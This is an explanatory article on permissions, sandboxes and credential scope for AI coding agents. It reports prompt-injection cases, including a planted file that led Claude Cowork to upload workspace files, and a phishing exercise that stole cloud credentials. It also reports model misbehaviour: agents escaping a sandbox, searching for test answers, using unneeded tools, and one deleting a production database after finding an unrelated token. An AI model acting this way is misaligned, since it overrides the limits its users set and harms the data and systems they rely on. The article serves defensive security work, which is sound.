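# Permissions and containment for AI agents in code editors, terminals, cloud platforms and build pipelines

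## What permissions and containment mean for an AI agent

An AI coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code on someone's behalf. It works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are well-known examples. Developers run them in a code editor, in a terminal (a text window for typing commands), on a cloud machine, or in a build pipeline, the automated system that builds, tests and releases software when its code changes. An agent can do whatever its environment allows, so the same model could damage only a scratch copy of a project in one environment but delete a customer database in another.

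A permission is a rule about which actions an AI agent may take, with or without asking a person first. Containment is a limit, enforced outside the model, on what the agent can reach, whatever it decides to do. Both matter more as agents receive more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that the company's developers now routinely give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but wider access has increased the blast radius, meaning everything an agent could damage or disclose if it acted wrongly.

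### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program that reads dates and is failing one of its tests. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model a prompt containing the request and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model replies with text that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a request to read the file that handles dates. Nothing happens on the machine until the harness finds the request in the reply and opens the file. The harness then adds the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. The model requests the test, and the harness runs it and adds the error message to the prompt. The model requests a change to one line, which the harness writes to disk, and then requests the test again. This time the test passes, and the loop ends when the model replies with a message for the developer instead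 of another tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex works this way. Each reply from the model is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, and one task can involve hundreds of calls. The model keeps no memory between queries, so the harness resends the whole conversation every time. Simon Willison's *How coding agents work* illustrates this with a short chat about a Python function that downloads a file. Anthropic says of its own product, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

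The model only produces text, so the harness can refuse a request or ask a person before anything happens. But a test that the harness runs is itself a program, and it may open files, start other programs and contact other machines without any new request passing through the loop. The agent may even have just written that test. Much of the difficulty with permissions comes from this gap between the action the harness approves and everything that action causes.

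### Permission and containment

Permission rules are part of the harness. In Claude Code, a developer can write rules that allow an action, deny it, or make the harness ask the user first. The harness checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. Anthropic stresses in its documentation that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. An instruction in the prompt never to publish code affects what the agent tries, but it doesn't change which actions the harness will carry out.

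A rule of this kind checks the form of a request, so it can miss a different request that has the same effect. For example, a rule that denies commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, misses a push with an option before the word "push". A rule that closes a folder to Claude Code's file tools does not stop a Python script from opening the folder itself. Anthropic therefore warns that a command rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from 2026, treats such rules as guardrails against accidents. The slides reproduce the instructor's own settings, with a warning not to copy them. These settings allow shell commands by default and deny about twenty well-known destructive ones. The instructor says the real protection comes from the habits of saving all work to a remote repository and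 reading every change.

Containment works at a lower level, usually through a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts the files, processes and network a program can use. Sandboxes vary in kind and strength. The operating system blocks a forbidden write or connection from inside the sandbox, no matter which program attempts it or how the agent phrased the command. OpenAI notes that the programs Codex starts, such as package managers and test runners, inherit the boundaries of its sandbox. If the date test tried to write outside the project folder, the write would fail even though the harness had approved the test.

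Codex has two separate settings for limiting an agent, described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. "Sandbox mode" determines what the agent's commands can technically do, and "approval policy" determines when the agent must stop and ask. A team can combine them as it likes. For example, it can limit an agent to reading and never have it ask, or let it write freely within its project but require it to ask before using the network. OpenAI also offers a mode with no sandbox and no approval prompts, but recommends against it.

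Permissions can still override containment. When a person approves a request to run a command outside the sandbox, that command is no longer contained. Containment can also cover less than the person who set it up assumes. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox applies to its own command tool, while tools that a user adds from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

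*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) used "confinement" to mean giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the data, which is close to what a team wants from a contained agent. One of the paper's design principles is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. For example, an agent that corrects a spelling mistake in a manual needs write access to the manual's folder but not the key that publishes the software. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone has misused a privilege.

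Two of their other principles help explain why command rules are weak. Under "fail-safe defaults", a system lists what it allows and refuses everything else. People soon complain about a mistake in such a list because it blocks something legitimate, but in normal use nobody may notice when a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through. "Complete mediation" requires a check on every access to every object. A harness can check every tool call, but not each file that a running test opens. The operating system can check those file accesses, which is a good reason to put the firm limits there.

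Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because nobody knows beforehand which files and commands a task will need. This makes it tempting to grant more access than necessary. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model five tools and a task that required only reading and writing files. In four of ten runs, the agent also used the tool for running commands. Ten runs are too few to establish a rate, but they show that an agent can use privileges it doesn't need even when no attacker is present.

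An agent often has a good deal of access that nobody decided to grant. Ambient authority is what a program can do merely because of where it runs. An agent that a developer starts in a terminal runs as that developer, so a test it launches can read the cloud password in the developer's home folder, even if the task was to fix a date. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, and that its commands can reach protected university data and authentication keys on the user's computer. Goel also tested this with secrets in environment variables, the named values that a system passes to the programs it starts. Without mitigations, all ten runs ended in unsafe behaviour. The obvious remedy is to remove the secrets from the environment beforehand, which works without changing the model.

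A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from two sources and uses one where it should have used the other. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its staff had let a compiler, a program that translates source code, write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics. That directory also held the company's billing records. The compiler let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system, working as designed, found that the compiler had the right to write there and allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

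Suppose a company's coding agent can read every repository. A contractor with no access to a confidential project can ask the agent to summarise it, and the agent will use its own access to do so. Goel describes a similar situation with enterprise agents. Hardy's solution was the "capability", an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written the debugging output using only the user's authority. Tymshare first tried a smaller fix, which let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Agents are likely to have the same problem, since one task may draw on the access of a user, a company and several outside services. It therefore matters a great deal what an agent's credentials (its passwords and keys) allow it to access.

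### Prompt injection

Hardy's user had to go through the compiler's one input for a file name, but an instruction to a language model can arrive in anything the model reads. In prompt injection, someone who should not be directing an agent plants instructions in material it reads, and the agent follows them. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack that also mixes trusted and untrusted content. According to his *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), prompt injection works because the user's request, the files and the web pages all end up in one sequence of tokens, the units of text a model processes, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which an attacker directly tricks a model into saying something embarrassing. In the earlier example, a comment in the date file would enter the prompt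 in the same way as the code around it.

Models now resist such attacks fairly well. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts against its model Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5 or 6% when the attacker can adapt over 100 attempts. Someone who can post to a public repository can easily try a hundred times, so the higher figure seems better for planning. Willison had already observed that stopping 95% of attacks is not good enough in web security.

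He advises looking at combinations of access. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. One connector to the code-hosting service GitHub gave an agent all three. The agent could read public issues, which anybody can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

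Removing one of Willison's three conditions is difficult for coding agents. Software Mansion's *Security* explains that the agent usually has to work on the private code, and that untrusted content includes search results, tool descriptions and any file the agent opens. The guide also considers it impractical to prevent outward communication. That may be too pessimistic, since Codex turns network access off by default, although this blocks tasks that need a download. Willison's combination also covers only theft. An agent can delete a database without sending anything out, so Software Mansion widens the condition on outward communication to include "meaningful side effects". An agent can also delete data without an attacker being involved.

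### Where harm comes from

Anthropic separates three sources of harm. In user misuse, someone directs the agent to do something harmful, either out of malice or by running a destructive command they do not understand. Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for. For example, Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to write down. The third source is external attackers, who use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent.

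Approval prompts help against a misbehaving model if the user reads them. They help much less when the harmful instruction comes from the user, and an outside attacker can trick a user into giving one. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One of the steps sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times. The instruction came from the user, so defences that judge the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the theft, namely keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing connection. The same limits would also work against a careless user or a misbehaving model.

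How much a team can rely on either kind of limit depends on the setting. An approval prompt is useless in a pipeline, where nobody is present to answer it, and for such runs OpenAI lists a configuration in which Codex can only read and never asks for approval. Pipelines also tend to have the most authority. Goel notes that an agent inside a sandbox may be able to trigger a pipeline job that holds production credentials, which give access to live systems. The table shows the usual case for each setting, though a team's configuration can change it considerably.

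| Setting | Who starts the agent | Is a person watching? | Whose machine? | Access that comes with the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code editor | The developer, while working on the code | Usually | The developer's | The open project, and through commands whatever the developer's account can reach |
| Terminal | The developer, or a script the developer wrote | Often, though less on long tasks | The developer's | The developer's files, stored keys and network, unless a sandbox narrows them |
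| Cloud platform | A person who hands over a task | Rarely during the work; someone reviews the result | The provider's | A copy of the repository, plus any secrets and network access that the team has configured |
| Build pipeline | An event in the repository, which may be an outsider's issue or pull request | No | A runner, the machine that executes pipeline jobs, belonging to the team or a provider | The job's credentials, which may include rights to change code, publish releases or alter production |

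## Working out how much an agent could damage

An agent can reach more than the access that comes with its setting. A key in the developer's home folder may give access to a server, and that server may control others. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) counts as blast radius only what one mistake or compromise can reach "before a new authorization decision is required". A team tracing these connections can therefore stop wherever another person or system has to make a new decision about whether to allow the action.

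### Tracing an agent's reach

The team first lists everything the agent can touch directly, including files, commands, environment variables, network addresses and tools. It then searches those items for credentials and adds whatever each credential gives access to. Next it adds anything that the listed systems can change or trigger. Each new system may hold more credentials, so the team repeats these steps until a full pass adds nothing.

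Suppose an agent has to fix a failing test in an online shop's repository. The shop and all the figures for it below are illustrative. The agent runs on a developer's laptop and can access the project folder and the developer's home folder. The home folder contains a key to the production database, which holds the shop's orders, and a token for the code-hosting service. The key adds the database to the list of things the agent could damage, and the token adds the shared branch, the version of the code that the whole team builds on. The team then asks what happens when that branch changes. If a person has to start each release by hand, the team can stop tracing the effects there.

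*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes six recurring gaps between an agent's task and its actual authority, which can serve as a checklist of items that are easy to miss. The approval settings may be too loose for the systems the agent can reach, or it may have plugins that nobody reviewed. Its connectors to other services may have administrative rights that the task doesn't need, and it may be able to read credentials that are too broad or last too long. It may act through machines that keep no record of who did what. An ordinary development session may also reach production without crossing any explicit boundary. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) adds another credential that is easy to overlook, the key the agent uses to log in to its own model provider.

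Jarmak warns that a list of tools also misses delegated authority. An agent that cannot delete a backup may still be able to take on an administrator's role, edit the access policy, or ask an unrestricted helper service to delete it. Jarmak recommends testing the agent's limits as well as defining them. Using the agent's ordinary identity, the team attempts a forbidden write and checks that the system refuses it. If the agent can obtain wider access for approved writes, the team also checks that the approved action works and that neighbouring destructive actions still fail. The results hold only for the configuration tested, so any change to a role or a tool calls for new tests.

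### Direct and indirect reach

Miller and Shapiro's 2003 paper *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes a program's "permission", which is what it can do to an object directly, from its "authority", which also includes what it can bring about through other programs. In their example, Bob cannot open a file, but Alice can, and she sends him copies. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file, even though he has no permission to open it. Karp and Miller (2026) discuss the same distinction on a mailing list, using the example of a service that updates a database on request. Anyone who may call the service has the authority to make that update.

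For a coding agent, the most important intermediary of this kind is often the pipeline, whose jobs can hold credentials that the agent lacks. Goel calls this privilege amplification. The agent doesn't need to exploit a flaw, since the pipeline is doing its normal work. A failed job may also print a key in a log that the agent can read, in which case the trace needs to be repeated with that key.

Tracing gives a conservative bound on what the agent could do, but it cannot predict what the agent will do. Miller and Shapiro point out that whether Bob ever gets access depends on how everyone between him and the file behaves. They describe the bound, which comes from the arrangement of access alone, as a reliable "no" or "maybe". The agent might damage the shop's database if a complete trace reaches it, but cannot otherwise.

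If an agent might be able to cause damage through other programs, a team can narrow its estimate by checking what those programs do. For example, a refund service may be able to write to the payments table but reject any refund above a fixed amount. An agent that can only call this service can do much less harm than one that can write to the table directly. The lower estimate holds only if the service enforces its limit correctly.

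### Actions that need more than one party

A simple trace is also less reliable when control is shared. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) explains that ordinary graph reachability cannot distinguish two conditions that must both hold from two alternative routes. A plain diagram would show two arrows whether a release needs both the agent's change and a colleague's approval, or only one of two keys. Diagrams can also make components look more independent than they are. If two approval services are under one administrator's account, anyone who controls that account can get past both.

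*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. For each outcome, it finds the smallest groups of participants that can cause it, where a participant may be the agent, the user or an automatic reviewer. The paper applies this method to 13 configurations of Codex and two other coding agents, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI.

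OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the agent's ordinary file-editing tool, but the agent can still edit files with its command tool. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes without user involvement in Plan mode as in the normal Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command tool, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. A team that counted only blocked tools could mistake the two Plan modes for equivalents.

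Approval requirements have a different effect. With full access, Codex could bring about all 599 outcomes alone. When it was set to ask for approval, 597 were still possible, but 279 of those also needed the user's agreement.

### A worked example

Chen and colleagues' count gives every outcome the same weight, so deleting a database counts no more than reading a single credentials file. To compare safeguards, a team also has to estimate the damage. Suppose the shop's developers start 2,000 agent sessions a year and 1 in 1,000 goes badly wrong, which makes two failures a year on average. Repairing the production database would take 240 staff hours, and repairing the shared branch would take 4. The simplest estimate assumes that every failure does the worst thing within reach:

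yearly upper bound = sessions × failure rate × hours to repair the worst reachable damage

If the agent can reach the database, the bound is 2,000 × 1/1,000 × 240 = 480 hours. The table shows how the bound changes with the agent's access and failure rate.

| Situation | Failures a year | Worst damage within reach | Yearly upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the production key | 2 | Database (240 hours) | 480 hours |
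| Same access, half the failure rate | 1 | Database (240 hours) | 240 hours |
| Production key removed | 2 | Shared branch (4 hours) | 8 hours |
| Key removed, but the branch deploys automatically | 2 | Database (240 hours) | 480 hours |
| Automatic deployment after a required review | 2 | Shared branch (4 hours) | 8 hours |

Halving the failure rate saves 240 hours, while removing one key saves 472. Goel's description of an agent as A = (M, T, E, P) helps explain the difference. The letters stand for the model, its tools, the environment in which they run, and the agent's authority. Risk arises when the authority exceeds what the task needs and spreads through the tools. A better model (M) makes failures rarer, but a failure can still do as much damage as before. Removing the key reduces the agent's authority (P), which limits the damage a failure can do.

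Automatic deployment removes the gain, even though the agent still doesn't have the key. The agent can now put code on the shared branch, and the pipeline installs it in production, where it runs with the shop's own access to the database. A required review prevents this as long as the agent cannot approve its own change, but the final figure of 8 hours holds only if reviewers catch every bad change. If they approve one bad change in twenty, the average damage per failure is at most 0.05 × 240 + 0.95 × 4 = 15.8 hours, and the yearly bound rises to about 32 hours.

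All these figures are bounds on an average, so losses in a bad year can exceed them. If the failures are independent, about one year in nineteen will have five or more of them. In the first row of the table, five failures could result in 1,200 lost hours.

The failure rate is the hardest input to estimate. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse, or about one per 1,900 sessions. That is roughly half the rate in the example, but it is uncertain. The researchers could count only failures that a developer objected to in the conversation, and all the sessions came from developers who had made their logs public. A language model rated the severity of each episode, and its ratings matched the experts' labels only 64% of the time.

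An error in the failure rate matters less when comparing safeguards, because it multiplies every row of the table by the same factor. Tang and colleagues' data also suggest focusing on reach. About three quarters of the damage that was easy to reverse affected only the code or the task at hand. Nine of the 11 episodes that were hard to reverse affected the wider project or systems outside it.

### What the sum leaves out

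Repair hours measure damage only when repair is possible. Jarmak recounts a practitioner's report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The same credentials also gave access to the backups, which the company could not recover. The account is self-reported, but a team can easily check its own systems for the same weakness. If the shop's production key also gave access to its backups, an agent could delete both, and staff could not restore the lost orders however long they worked.

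Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, classify actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But Claude judged each call on its own, and one coding task can involve hundreds of calls. Anthropic also cautions that the averages can hide a few uses with much higher stakes.

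Leaked data is harder still to express in hours. The shop can restore a table of orders, but it can't take back its customers' addresses once a stranger has copied them. *Owner-Harm* (2026), a classification of the ways an agent can hurt the person or company it works for, lists leaked credentials and exposed private data separately from destroyed assets. It also includes hijacking, in which an attacker gains lasting control of the agent and uses the owner's access through it. Making the agent read-only doesn't prevent disclosure because, as Jarmak notes, anything the agent can read may also leave through its output. A team therefore needs a second estimate for disclosure, based on whose data the agent can read and how sensitive that data is.

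The damage also depends on how soon someone notices it. Someone will probably notice a missing database within minutes. If an agent corrupts some of the orders, the errors can spread unnoticed into invoices and newer backups for weeks. Data theft may be even harder to notice. Anthropic warns that when text planted in a tool's output leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

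Finally, failures tend to come in groups. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that exposed production passwords and repeated the mistake across ten sessions. Tang and colleagues found a weaker form of this pattern in visible failures, most of them minor. A session had a 52% chance of a failure if the previous session in the same repository had one, compared with 34% otherwise. Different people's agents can also fail together. In the simulated deployments in *CARI* (2026), a malicious service that ten developers' agents depended on compromised an average of 8.5 to 9.9 of them, depending on the model.

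If the failure rate is right, the yearly average stays the same when failures come in groups, but a team has to prepare for them differently. The shop could have no failures for four years and ten in the fifth, which still averages two a year. Its staff might then have to repair several systems at once, but the repair times in the sum assume that they can deal with each one separately.

### How readily agents use excess access

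The worked example assumes that a failing agent does the worst it can. A related question is how often an agent goes beyond its task when its access allows it to, which Goel examined in a small experiment with a GPT-5.1 agent. The experiment draws on six categories of risk. One is capability–intent mismatch, in which the agent has more powerful tools than its task requires. Two others are indirect leaks of secrets, for instance in the error log of a failed job, and changes to stored state that outlast the session, such as an altered configuration file that affects later deployments. The remaining three are ambient authority leakage, prompt injection and composition, in which a chain of individually harmless tool calls does damage.

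The agent had five tools, which let it read files, write files, run commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. Each of the four scenarios represented one of the categories. The agent ran each scenario ten times without safeguards and ten times with a safeguard designed for that scenario, making 80 runs in total. A run counted as unsafe if the agent exceeded the scope of its task by using a privileged tool unnecessarily, accessing a secret or sending data out.

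| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Task success without / with | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability–intent mismatch: commands used for a task that needs only files | A list of allowed tools | 40% | 0% | 70% / 60% | +36 seconds |
| Prompt injection: instructions planted in repository files | Content filtering | 90% | 50% | 100% / 100% | +3,219 seconds |
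| Ambient authority leakage: secrets in environment variables | Removing the secrets | 100% | 0% | 100% / 100% | +23 seconds |
| Composition: pipeline scripts that send out secrets | Checking scripts against a policy | 100% | 0% | 100% / 100% | −208 seconds |

The fall to zero is almost guaranteed for the tool list and the removal of secrets, because an agent cannot use a command tool it doesn't have or read a secret that isn't there. A content filter has to tell planted instructions from legitimate text in the same files, and half the runs with the filter were still unsafe. The filter was also by far the slowest safeguard, because the agent kept retrying to get around the filtered content. The policy check saved time by reducing exploratory tool calls.

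Even if the true rate of unsafe behaviour with a safeguard were 25%, ten clean runs in a row would occur about one time in eighteen. The drop from nine unsafe runs to five with content filtering is also weak evidence that the filter works. If it had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in seven. The drop in task success from 70% to 60% is a difference of one run.

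The rates also measure different things. The 40% counts runs in which the agent used a tool it didn't need, and no secrets leaked in those runs. Goel used one OpenAI model and four synthetic scenarios, and tested each safeguard only against the failure it was meant to prevent. OpenAI has since released newer models. Goel limits the reported rates to this setup and notes that production agents often legitimately need broader access.

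In three of the four scenarios, the agent completed its task in every run without safeguards, although at least 90% of those runs were unsafe. Jarmak reports a similar pattern from a much larger test by Zhou and colleagues in 2026. They ran 20 combinations of harness and model on 328 tasks with planted risks, 6,560 trials in all. The agents behaved unsafely in 68% of trials, and in 66% of trials they both behaved unsafely and completed the task. A finished task is therefore poor evidence that the agent stayed within its limits. Because every task contained a planted risk, the 68% figure does not estimate how often agents behave unsafely in ordinary work. Safety also varied between combinations of harness and model, so a team that wants a rate for its own agent has to test the combination it uses.

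## Credentials and how far they reach

In the shop example, a single key in a developer's home folder raised the bound on yearly repairs from 8 hours to 480. A credential can do this because the system that receives it usually checks only that it is genuine. The production database would accept the key from the developer, a thief, or an agent that found it while working on something else.

Four properties determine how much a credential adds to an agent's blast radius. Its scope is the set of systems it opens and the actions it permits there. Its lifetime is the time until it expires or someone revokes it. Its identity is the person or program whose rights the receiving system applies and whose name appears in the log. The fourth property is whether the agent can read the secret itself, which would let it copy the secret into a file, a log or a message.

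A short lifetime mainly limits the damage from theft. A credential stolen at a random moment stays valid for half its lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and six months for a one-year key. But an agent that already holds a valid token can delete a database in seconds, so a short lifetime does little against the agent's own mistakes. A narrow scope limits the damage from both theft and mistakes.

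### Keys in files and narrower tokens

The simplest credential is a long-lived key in a file. A developer creates the key on a provider's website and saves it in the home folder, where command-line tools look for it. The key works until someone revokes it, and any program that runs under the developer's account can usually read it. The cloud credentials in Anthropic's phishing exercise were in such a file. Moving the key to an environment variable adds little protection, since the commands an agent runs inherit those variables.

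Many companies keep their keys in a vault, a service that stores secrets, gives them to programs that prove their identity, and records each request. A vault reduces the number of stray copies and makes keys easier to replace. But an agent that is allowed to request a key still receives it in readable form.

A developer can limit the damage by creating a narrower token. For example, the shop's agent could have a token that covers only the shop's repository and lets it read code and open pull requests, but not change settings. The token is still stored in a file and carries the developer's identity, but a thief could do much less with it.

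A token's scope includes both the systems it covers and the actions it permits on them, and providers don't always let customers limit both. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes four levels of access offered by Railway, which hosts other companies' software and for which he wrote the article. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and a project token can be narrowed to a single environment, such as the test system. The fourth level is for outside applications that act for a user with permissions the user has explicitly granted. The first three levels limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab does not describe any limit on what it can do there. A token that can do anything within one project can still delete that project's database.

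### Tokens that a pipeline obtains by proving its identity

A pipeline can avoid storing a long-lived key altogether. It uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a protocol for proving identity that builds on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting access. Suppose the shop's pipeline has to install a new version on a cloud provider's machines:

1. An administrator tells the cloud provider to trust identity statements from the pipeline service and sets conditions. For example, only jobs from the shop's repository that run on its main branch may use the "release" role.
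2. When a job starts, it asks the pipeline service for an identity token. This is a signed statement that names the repository, the branch and the intended recipient, and it expires within minutes.
3. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider, which verifies the signature and compares the contents with the administrator's conditions.
4. If they match, the provider returns an access token for the release role, which typically expires within about an hour.

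Nobody has to store a cloud key in the repository or the pipeline's settings, so there is no permanent key to steal. The access token also identifies the job rather than an employee. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) names SPIFFE, a framework that can give running programs a cryptographic identity in a similar way, including programs outside a pipeline.

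This exchange does not narrow the role's permissions, so if the release role can delete the database, a job with the token can too. Loose conditions are also dangerous, because if the administrator accepts any branch, anyone who can create one may be able to obtain the token. An agent running inside the job can often request tokens itself, because the cloud provider identifies the job but not the program within it that made the request. How a pipeline divides its work into jobs therefore matters as much as the protocol.

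### Tokens that act on behalf of a user

In the earlier example, a contractor used a company's agent to read about a confidential project, because the agent worked with its own broad access. A delegated token prevents this if the service that receives it applies two limits:

what the agent may do = what the user may do ∩ what the user has granted to the agent

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. The contractor is not allowed to read the confidential project, so the agent cannot read it when working for the contractor. If an employee who can read and delete files grants the agent only read access, the agent cannot delete anything for that employee.

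Agents usually obtain such a token through OAuth. The agent's application sends the user to the service's login page, which lists the permissions the application wants. The user logs in and approves them, and the service issues a token to the application, which never receives the user's password. According to Booth and colleagues, OAuth is also the main method of authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

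When one agent passes work to another, an extension of OAuth lets it exchange its token for a new one that names both the user and the program acting for them. The new token can grant less access than the original, but the extension does not require this, so the token service has to enforce it. Naming both parties also makes the log more useful, because the log attributes everything to the user when an agent uses the user's own token. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people while still linking each agent's actions to the person who authorised them.

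Delegating a user's rights to an agent does little to contain it when those rights are very broad. A database administrator who grants an agent full access, for example, also lets it delete the database. Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and suggests that the answer may be a mixture of the two.

### Using a key without reading it

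Secret injection lets an agent use a key without seeing it. The agent runs in a sandbox, and a proxy outside the sandbox holds the key and relays the agent's network requests. To open a pull request, for example, the agent sends a request with either no key or a placeholder. The proxy checks that the request is going to the code-hosting service, adds the real key, forwards the request and passes the reply back to the agent. The key to the agent's own model provider can be kept outside the sandbox in the same way.

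The proxy has to alter requests that programs normally encrypt end to end, so the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy can then read all the traffic it handles. Databases and other services that don't use ordinary web requests may need their own proxies.

Anthropic uses a related design in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine receives a weaker token that works only for that session and can be revoked without affecting the user's credentials. The code can read this token, but a thief could do much less with it than with the user's password.

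| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | Whose identity? | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in a file | Often a whole account | Until someone revokes it | The key's owner | Yes |
| Narrow personal token | Chosen projects and sometimes chosen actions | Often weeks or months | The developer | Yes |
| Pipeline token obtained through OIDC | One role | Usually minutes or hours | The pipeline job | Usually, if it runs in that job |
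| Delegated token | The overlap between the user's rights and the permissions granted | Often short, but renewable | The user, ideally with the agent named as well | Depends on where the harness keeps it |
| Injected key | Whatever the key covers, minus any requests the proxy refuses | As long as the proxy serves the session | The key's owner | No |

Secret injection prevents the agent from leaking the key, but the agent can still misuse the access while the session lasts. A proxy that checks only the destination will add the key to a request that deletes the repository, just as it would to one that reads it. To prevent the deletion, the team has to give the proxy a key with fewer permissions or have it refuse certain actions. Replies can also expose other secrets to the agent, such as a database password stored in project settings that the key lets it read.

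An attacker can even supply their own API key. Anthropic describes a case in which a security researcher placed a malicious file in a Claude Cowork workspace. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to that account through Anthropic's service. The network filter allowed the upload because the product needs access to that address to work. Hiding the user's credentials could not have prevented this, since the attack didn't use them. Anthropic added a proxy that rejects requests to its service that lack the session's own token.

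Railway also recommends connecting agents without storing a key on disk. With its MCP server, the user logs in through a browser, chooses which projects the agent may reach, and gives it a short-lived token and a fixed set of tools. The agent can't take actions that no tool offers, but it can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project or at the wrong time, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" goes too far.

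### The PocketOS deletion

Railway published that advice after an agent deleted a customer's production database. The customer, PocketOS, makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of that day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

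PocketOS was using the agent in the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, PocketOS's test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single request. That request deleted the production database and its volume-level backups within nine seconds.

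When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but such a mistake fits the rest of the account. The agent also listed the instructions it had broken, including a rule against running destructive Git commands unless asked. These rules existed only in its prompt, so Railway's system could not enforce them.

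The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Railway later did, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the recovery. The nine-second deletion that Jarmak recounts appears to be the same case, and if so, that loss was not permanent.

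Crane and Railway agree that the agent found a token on a PocketOS machine and that the token could delete production volumes. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says that nothing in the process warned that it could do more. Abdelwahab describes it as a long-lived token with access to the entire account, the broadest kind Railway offers.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no limits by action, environment or resource and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed, but admits that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest path gave too much access. Each seems to be partly right. Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, so Crane's description is too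 sweeping, and a staging-only token would have prevented the deletion. But managing the live service's domains presumably required access to production, and Abdelwahab mentions no token that allowed changing domains but not deleting volumes. A token for the production project therefore might not have prevented the deletion.

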